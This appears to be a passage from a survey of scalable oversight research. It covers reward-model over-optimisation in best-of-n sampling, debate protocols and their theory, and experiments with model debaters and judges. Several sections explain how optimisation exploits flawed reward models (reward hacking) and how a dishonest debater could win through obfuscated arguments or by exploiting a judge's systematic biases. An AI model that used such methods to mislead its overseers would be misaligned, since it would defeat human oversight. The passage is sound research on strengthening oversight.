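Training the reward model for longer does not replace new comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data, so their law can't be used to predict how much optimisation a new dataset will support.

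*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* fills this gap. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL that the policy may use, the best attainable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

While K is below log M, the gain grows as √K (that is, d), which matches the first term of the older law. Once K passes log M, more optimisation adds no gain and may do harm. A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

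The argument behind the law assumes that the rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these will suit any given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so a policy can at most pick the best of about 2pM. The highest of m normal draws is around σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The paper also constructs a dataset and a policy that achieve a gain of the same order.

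The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For every trained proxy, the researchers tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the law explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the law. The tests did favour the law for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Under either form, each additional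 comparison raises the peak by less than the one before.

The law describes a policy that stops at the best possible point, which the researchers found using gold scores that a developer wouldn't have. They fitted each proxy separately, so the law has no term for the reward model's size. They increased M by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve. The experiments used no human preferences, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting already sampled answers instead of training a policy.

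The old law also suggests collecting fresh comparisons during training and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the true reward by β·d·log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four stages would add about 1.9 to a reward of 1.36. They assume that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction. The gain also depends on someone labelling the policy's latest answers.

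### A less greedy way to choose

In best-of-n, a larger n makes the sample more likely to include a good answer, but it also selects more strongly for a high reward-model score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analysed this trade-off through coverage, which describes how readily the starting policy produces the answers that a better policy would give. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of the better policy's probability of an answer to the starting policy's, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the starting policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a policy that gives only those correct solutions, in the same proportions, has C = 100.

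Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as the search finds better answers, and the second grows as it finds more errors. The two balance at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), where the shortfall is about (Cε²)^(1/3). A reward model that is wrong by a full point on one answer in 10,000 has ε = 0.01. With C = 100, the best n is about 460 and the shortfall is about 0.22. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n does this badly in some cases, and that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(Cε²), which is 0.10 here.

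Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit. It sets a threshold score, rejects every answer below it, and accepts each remaining answer with probability proportional to its margin above the threshold. A separate parameter controls how strongly the method favours high scores. Suppose four equally likely answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Best-of-n always returns the fourth. With the parameter at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and InferenceTimePessimism returns the third answer a quarter of the time and the fourth three-quarters of the time. Because the parameter limits how much more likely any answer can become, a rare and badly overrated answer can't dominate the output as n grows.

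This avoids the unlimited decline of best-of-n, although true reward can still fall somewhat. The guarantee sets a minimum true reward for every sufficiently large n, so a policy that starts above this minimum may drop towards it as n increases. Reaching the better result also takes more samples, about 1,000 in the example.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

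| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest scorer on GSM8K, best-of-n did worse than the policy without selection, and pessimism prevented the loss. Most other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best parameter setting but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which might have done better with fewer samples.

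### How accurate the scorer has to be

Worst-case bounds don't show how often more sampling hurts in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) separates datasets where best-of-n leads to reward hacking from those where it doesn't. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) studied a case simple enough to solve with formulas. A model trained by linear regression makes k guesses at a number, and a judge scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's own estimate.

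If the judge's estimate is exactly right, the top-scoring guess is the one closest to the truth. The closest of k guesses typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/k, so the squared error falls as 1/k², and doubling the number of guesses cuts it to a quarter. If the judge's estimate is off by c, the top-scoring guess is the one closest to that wrong estimate, so the squared error approaches c² as k grows.

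Halder and Pehlevan also selected guesses at random, with a preference for those the judge scored higher. If the judge was close enough to the truth, the error fell steadily as the number of guesses, k, grew. Otherwise, the error rose once k passed an optimal value. Greedier selection required a more accurate judge, which supports the case for selecting less greedily when the judge is weak.

Their tests on language models broadly match the simple model. When Llama-3-8B answered GSM8K questions and a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers, accuracy peaked at a limited number of samples. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check each step of a solution, error fell almost steadily along a power law, though with a different exponent from the simple model's. The two judges were about the same size, so a judge's training can determine whether more sampling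 helps. But nobody can yet use the theory to calculate how accurate a real judge must be, because the answer depends on quantities that can't be measured in a language model.

An average can also rise while some tasks get worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models in 60 cases. Raising the number of candidate actions from 1 to 75 increased average safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent with an imperfect verifier, and to 49.8 per cent with a perfect one. But in one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at 30 candidates to 70 per cent at 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. The paper chose this group because the effect was strong there, so this result doesn't show how common such declines are.

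### What size, data and selection each contribute

Of the three remedies, a larger reward model offers the best evidence that spending compute on the overseer raises true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it allowed the policy to be optimised further before quality fell. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, using a different scorer changed the best-of-n result by almost 19 points, while changing the selection rule changed it by at most 6.5. Size doesn't fully explain the scorer effect, since those scorers were also trained differently and the 3-billion-parameter one did best on MATH.

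More comparisons raise the highest reward a policy can reach, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the main cost is labelling. They may be more useful for setting a limit on the search. A developer who increases n a thousandfold with the same preference data should expect little benefit and possibly some harm.

A better selection rule is a structural change, and theory and experiment disagree about whether it becomes more valuable as reward models improve. In the worst-case analysis, a tenfold cut in the reward model's error ε reduces the shortfall of best-of-n by a factor of 4.6 and that of pessimism by a factor of 10, so pessimism's relative advantage grows. On GSM8K, however, the advantage was largest with the weakest reward model and had disappeared with the two strongest. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because all their tasks had answers that were simply right or wrong,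 and a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal for such tasks. They suggest that judging whole proofs might give a different result.

Even a cautious rule relies only on the reward model's scores, so it can't distinguish an excellent but unusual answer from an overrated one. Debate might help, because an opposing model can point out faults that the reward model missed.

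## What theory says debate gains from more compute

Debate is the clearest candidate for using more compute to improve oversight because, in theory, the debaters can do more computation on harder questions while the judge's task stays small. The theorems behind this claim hold only under certain conditions, and researchers have changed the rules of debate more than once to make those conditions easier to meet.

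### The game and a disputed sum

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a zero-sum game between two models. Each model chooses its own answer to the same question, and the answers may match. The models then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because the game is zero-sum, each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The models learn by playing against themselves, as Go programs do. After training, a developer can use their answers without holding a debate, so most of the compute goes into training.

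The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A disputed sum shows why that might be true. Suppose eight invoices for £31, £46, £58, £22, £67, £15, £84 and £39 add up to £362, but Alice claims the total is £372. Whenever Bob challenges a total, Alice must split it into two parts.

| Alice's claim | Her two parts | Part that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
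| All eight come to 372 | 157 and 215 | The last four, 215 |
| The last four come to 215 | 82 and 133 | The last two, 133 |
| The last two come to 133 | 84 and 49 | The eighth invoice, 49 |

The judge looks at the eighth invoice, sees £39 and rules against Alice. Her parts must add up to the total she claimed, so if the total is false, at least one part is false too. The same is true each time a false part is split, until the error is in a single invoice. If she had told the truth, every part that Bob could challenge would have been correct.

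The judge checked three additions and one invoice. With about a million invoices, the judge would check 20 additions and one invoice, but Bob would have to add up all the invoices to know which parts to challenge. Doubling the number of invoices doubles the debaters' work and gives the judge one more addition to check.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues compared debate with three classes of yes-or-no problem. Computer scientists define these classes by how the work grows with the length of the question, n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

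- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. To show that a number has a factor below some limit, for example, one only has to produce the factor.
- PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one.

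Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program. On its own, the program can solve problems in P, and if a single model supplies evidence for it to check, it can also solve problems in NP. When two models, Alice and Bob, debate, Alice must find a statement that survives every reply Bob could make, and each further exchange extends the range of problems the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

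The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one experiment, which was tiny, a classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing programs chose the pixels.

### How much the judge has to read

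A polynomial amount of work could still be far too much for a person, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much work human oversight takes. Its "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

They treat a calculation as a circuit of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs. The total is

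log₂ s + 3.

The judge reads about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 33 bits for one with a billion, so a thousand times as much computation adds only ten bits. Using the same technique, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only in proportion to log n for every problem in PSPACE. They prove the same for a slightly larger class that allows some fixed advice for each question length.

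If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, no protocol can let the judge read far fewer than log₂ n bits. A judge who reads k bits, using each to decide where to look next, has fewer than 2^k places to look across all the paths the judge could take. Those places must include all n bits of the question, so k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge look at random places saves at most a few bits.

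The paper concludes that a million-bit question takes about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum. If the calculation takes n² gates, where n is the number of bits in the question, the formula guarantees a correct verdict only with about 43 queries. Both numbers are small, but Alice still has to write out the whole calculation, and the proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

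### Flaws that neither side can find

No trained model plays debate perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect players would also be honest, but they had no proof. They also worried that training might cycle, with both models becoming honest and losing the ability to expose lies, after which one starts lying again and wins.

Even a skilled and honest debater may lose because winning would take too much compute. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a very long number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both of them that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one range does, but he can't tell which. If he guesses, she divides the range he picked and makes the same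 claim about the smaller ranges. His chance of reaching a factor through repeated guesses is negligible.

This is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that would take either side a lot of compute to find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says such arguments arose naturally in her experiments. Giving both models more compute might not help, because Alice may then be able to split her argument into even harder claims.

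Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a first reply, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponential resources. The method requires debaters to write out in full an argument that a human could check. Alice's argument about the prime number would then have to rule out every possible factor, which would take her far too long. But this requirement also creates a lot of work for honest debaters. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. The method therefore suits only problems that have a complete, checkable argument of manageable length.

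### Letting the opponent be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, the reply from 2025, avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses one claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward proportional to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

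In the earlier prime number example, suppose Alice claims that each of ten ranges contains no factor, but one of them does. Bob states that exactly one of her claims is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim she pursues, his estimate will probably be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, he can give 99 per cent for each part and will probably be off by only one point. Nor can she exploit the flaw, because she can't find it. She also loses at the start, because her reward there depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, and he has already said that the number is almost certainly not prime.

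The method works only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, with ρ fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, a proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail.

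With d levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
- For any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is an allowance that he can reduce by using more compute.

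Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part holds even for unstable arguments, so a false argument still can't win on average. However, Alice also loses with a true argument if it is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in this theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the proof now uses the definition given above.

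Bob needs a multiple of Alice's compute, and the bound on that multiple grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η². Splitting each claim into one more part raises q by one and multiplies the bound by more than eight, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false claims. Reducing η also raises the bound sharply. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and η must be smaller than that to be useful, so 1/η² is more than 16 million. This is only an upper bound, and Bob may need much less compute in practice. The extra compute gives him a usable training signal. If he guessed which claim to challenge, with q = 10 and d = 5, he would catch a hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the theory requires on the order of 1,000 debates to catch one.

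The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him with a learning procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and getting those could take exponential compute. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but whether ordinary training would find him is an open question.

### Mistakes that the judge makes every time

All these results rely on the judge being right about the last small step. More judging easily corrects occasional random mistakes. If judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and a majority of seven about 0.3 per cent.

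A judge who always makes the same mistake, such as accepting a particular fallacy, is more dangerous because Alice only needs to build her argument so that its false step is that mistake. Bob can point the judge to that exact step and still lose. More compute makes this weakness easier to find, as it does in best-of-n sampling against a flawed reward model.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem, which they call "judge hacking". They show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They also predict that adding jurors won't help if the jurors share the same bias. In that case, using more compute for judging would only repeat the same wrong verdict.

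People have biases that a debater could use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who explicitly mentioned a bias in a debater's argument still sided with that debater in 8 of 13 cases, about as often as judges who noticed no bias. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that only the debaters' capacity limits debate once judges pass some threshold of ability, and that nobody knew whether people were above it.

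### What comes from design and what from compute

In these theorems, whether compute helps the judge depends on how the debate is designed. With the same two models and the same budget, Alice can win with the false claim about the prime number in the original game but not in prover-estimator debate. The difference is that people changed who picks the next claim and allowed Bob to express doubt without locating the flaw. Designers also decide whether the parts must add up to the whole and what the judge finally checks.

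Under a given set of rules, compute determines which questions the debaters can handle. How much the honest side needs depends on the protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, it depends on the length of the full argument and doesn't rise with the dishonest side's resources. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, Bob, needs compute in proportion to that of the overseen model, Alice, so a developer who gives Alice ten times as much compute should expect to give Bob ten times as much too. This is practical if Bob needs only a small multiple of Alice's compute, but the theory doesn't show that the multiple is small.

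None of the theorems predicts an error rate for real models or how fast it would fall with more compute. They also don't compare debate with other uses of the same compute, such as asking a stronger judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the amount the judge reads would still grow only logarithmically if the debaters had limited compute or were actual language models.

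## Debate between models not trained for it

Researchers can test debate without training by prompting existing models to argue in front of a judge. A developer could use more compute by choosing stronger debaters, letting them speak more often, generating many critiques and keeping the best, or adding judges. Experiments since 2024 have tried all of these, and most of the gains depend more on the choice of debaters and judges than on how much they write.

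### Hidden texts and visible answers

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Many experiments assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always sides with the consultant gets 50% accuracy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate the answers to questions about texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill at winning. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this as exactly what oversight researchers want to see, because the answers become more truthful as the models get better at debating.

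Consultancy showed the opposite trend. Judges in the same experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*. Greater capability therefore helped the judge only when another model argued the other side. Debaters also seem to need some minimum level of skill. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2023 study with hidden texts found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

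Debate may help a judge who can't read the text because the debaters find the relevant passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the text. In another 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave weak model judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and hid nothing from them. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone. Stronger debaters still made the judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

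### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their version, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees. The same model plays both roles. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

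The judge's score was its macro-F1, the plain average of its F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision (how often that verdict is right) and recall (the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it). Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts them all is 70 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41 per cent because its F1 score for "incorrect" is zero. A judge that rejects 15 of the 30 wrong solutions and 5 of the 70 correct ones is 80 per cent accurate, with a macro-F1 of 73 per cent. A large gain in macro-F1 can therefore accompany a much smaller gain in accuracy.

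The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns give the share of reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
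| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the changes in the other two are not. Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions matters if the verdicts are used as rewards, because rewarding a wrong solution trains the policy to produce more like it.

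Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two requirements. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The critic solved more problems than the judge in every pair, so being better at solving them isn't enough. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, solved 65 per cent of the programming problems and Qwen3-4B solved 52 per cent, but as a critic the larger model classified solutions only 0.7 points better than the smaller one did by itself. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions.

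In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges also checked fewer solutions themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to report what each side had claimed. More capable debaters can't help a judge that responds in this way.

Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis that fits their data rather than an established law. Both parts held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either part alone would be enough. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of other differences in ability. The size of the gain also depended on how the judge was prompted. With Qwen3.5-122B as debater, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better after consultancy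 and about the same after debate.

Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly. A separate judge is most useful when the critic might mislead. The experiment didn't test that case, because the critics were free to agree and nobody had trained them to win.

### More speeches and stronger critiques

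Extra speeches had no measurable benefit in these experiments. In the pairs that gained from debate, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the full exchange, and gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also gave consultancy twice the compute by adding a second independent consultant. This did not close the gap with debate, so more text alone does not explain the gain there. They have not yet run that comparison on the puzzles.

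A developer could instead spend the compute on finding better critiques. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). The team sampled many arguments and favoured the ones that won, to imitate how training would push each debater towards winning arguments. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

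The calculation starts with the critiques of a single solution. It ranks them from 1 to 50 by how far they lower the judge's probability, with 50 the most damaging, and gives the critique at rank r the weight

(r/50)^m − ((r − 1)/50)^m.

Each critique's weight is the chance that best-of-m sampling would pick it. At m = 1 every critique has a weight of 2 per cent, and at m = 10 the most damaging one has 18 per cent. The solution's score is the weighted average of the judge's probabilities. Best-of-n sampling then favours the solutions with the highest scores, and the team measured how often the selected solution was correct.

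Without a critic, stronger selection among solutions to programming problems increased the judge's approval but reduced the solutions' accuracy, as expected with over-optimisation. Adding a critic countered this effect on the programming problems and on formal proofs in the language Lean. However, optimising the critic more, by raising m from 1 to 10, made almost no difference to accuracy on these two tasks or on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and most of the apparent gains were within the margin of error.

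The results behind that average varied by question. Harder selection of critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the strongest critiques contained a numerical counterexample. It hurt on one problem where even the strongest critique contained none.

Selecting for persuasiveness can also favour a critique that contains an error. In one case, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer had used an incorrect formula. A critique that found no counterexample left the judge's probability that the program was correct at 0.59. Another lowered it to zero by claiming that, for a star with two arms, each one step long, the formula gave 6 but the answer was 4. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step out, one step back and an average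 of three more to reach the other tip.

Gould and colleagues don't conclude that optimising the critic is useless. Their main experiment had only 28 questions, the debaters could not reason privately before writing, and best-of-10 applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. More compute for the critic may also have helped in a way the flat curve doesn't show, because even at m = 1 the procedure averages the judge's probability over 50 critiques. According to a follow-up comment under the post, this averaging had a large effect, while searching for the strongest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals.

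Rebuttals mattered more in Arcadia Alignment's experiments than in Elasky and colleagues'. In the former, they raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. The critics' instructions may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with the proposer, but Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked correct solutions as well as wrong ones and gave the proposer something to answer. If so, the value of an extra turn depends on how the critic is instructed.

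The team also gave proposers more thinking tokens, to match the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. A Lean proof may depend more on one long, uninterrupted line of reasoning than on an outside objection.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after each debate. In one debate, the models disagreed about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to choose the second answer.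 About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The study collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, but the human figures in the table come from only one of them. Those figures are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, people's accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. That group started 10 points higher than the group in the table, so it had less room to improve, but it also finished 9 points lower.

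Even after a debate, people were less accurate than any of these models had been before one. The models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had few mistakes to correct and could make many correct answers wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore ran the models again with prompts that told half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which lowered the judges' overall starting accuracy to between 50 and 54 per cent. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but did not significantly improve it for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. A model that keeps to its belief may simply be following its instructions, so it is hard to know how closely these results resemble a person changing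 their mind.

The critic-judge condition only partly applies to these results. Elasky and colleagues let the critic say what it thought, but Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so their study has no critic's verdict to compare with the judge's. Both studies still found that models of broadly similar ability can react to a debate in opposite ways.

Reading arguments for both sides doesn't always help people either. Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4, which the participants knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so deferring to it already worked well. Carro and colleagues' human judges began with less than 50 per cent accuracy, so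 debate had far more errors to correct.

Human judges' confidence after the debate was a useful guide to which of their verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of their experiments and found that 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These high-confidence verdicts made up little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could keep them and send the other questions to more judges.

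### Larger panels

With human judges, voting brought the largest gains. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent under a simple majority, and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Individual judges improved by 16 points and groups by just over 19, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Carro and colleagues calculated these votes from judgements they had already collected, and did not test whether larger human groups do better. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

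Larger panels of model judges brought no significant gain:

| Procedure | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, copies of one model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, different models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

The design gave extra judges little chance to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave a majority of each panel (two of three judges, or four of seven) the same general belief, and made that belief false in half of the panels. All the judges in the voting experiments were also copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts created the judges' errors and often made most of a panel share them. If the judges had kept to their assigned beliefs, panels of any size would have been right about half the time. The result fits the prediction that extra judges don't help when they share a bias, but it can't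 show how much a panel with independent errors would improve as it grew.

Using different models made more difference than adding copies of one. When seven judges from a mix of five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did so, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Carro and colleagues attributed the difference to how judges in the minority responded. Among the copies, judges facing a wrong majority abandoned the correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those facing a correct majority adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the mix of models may not explain the whole effect.

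## Debate used in reinforcement learning

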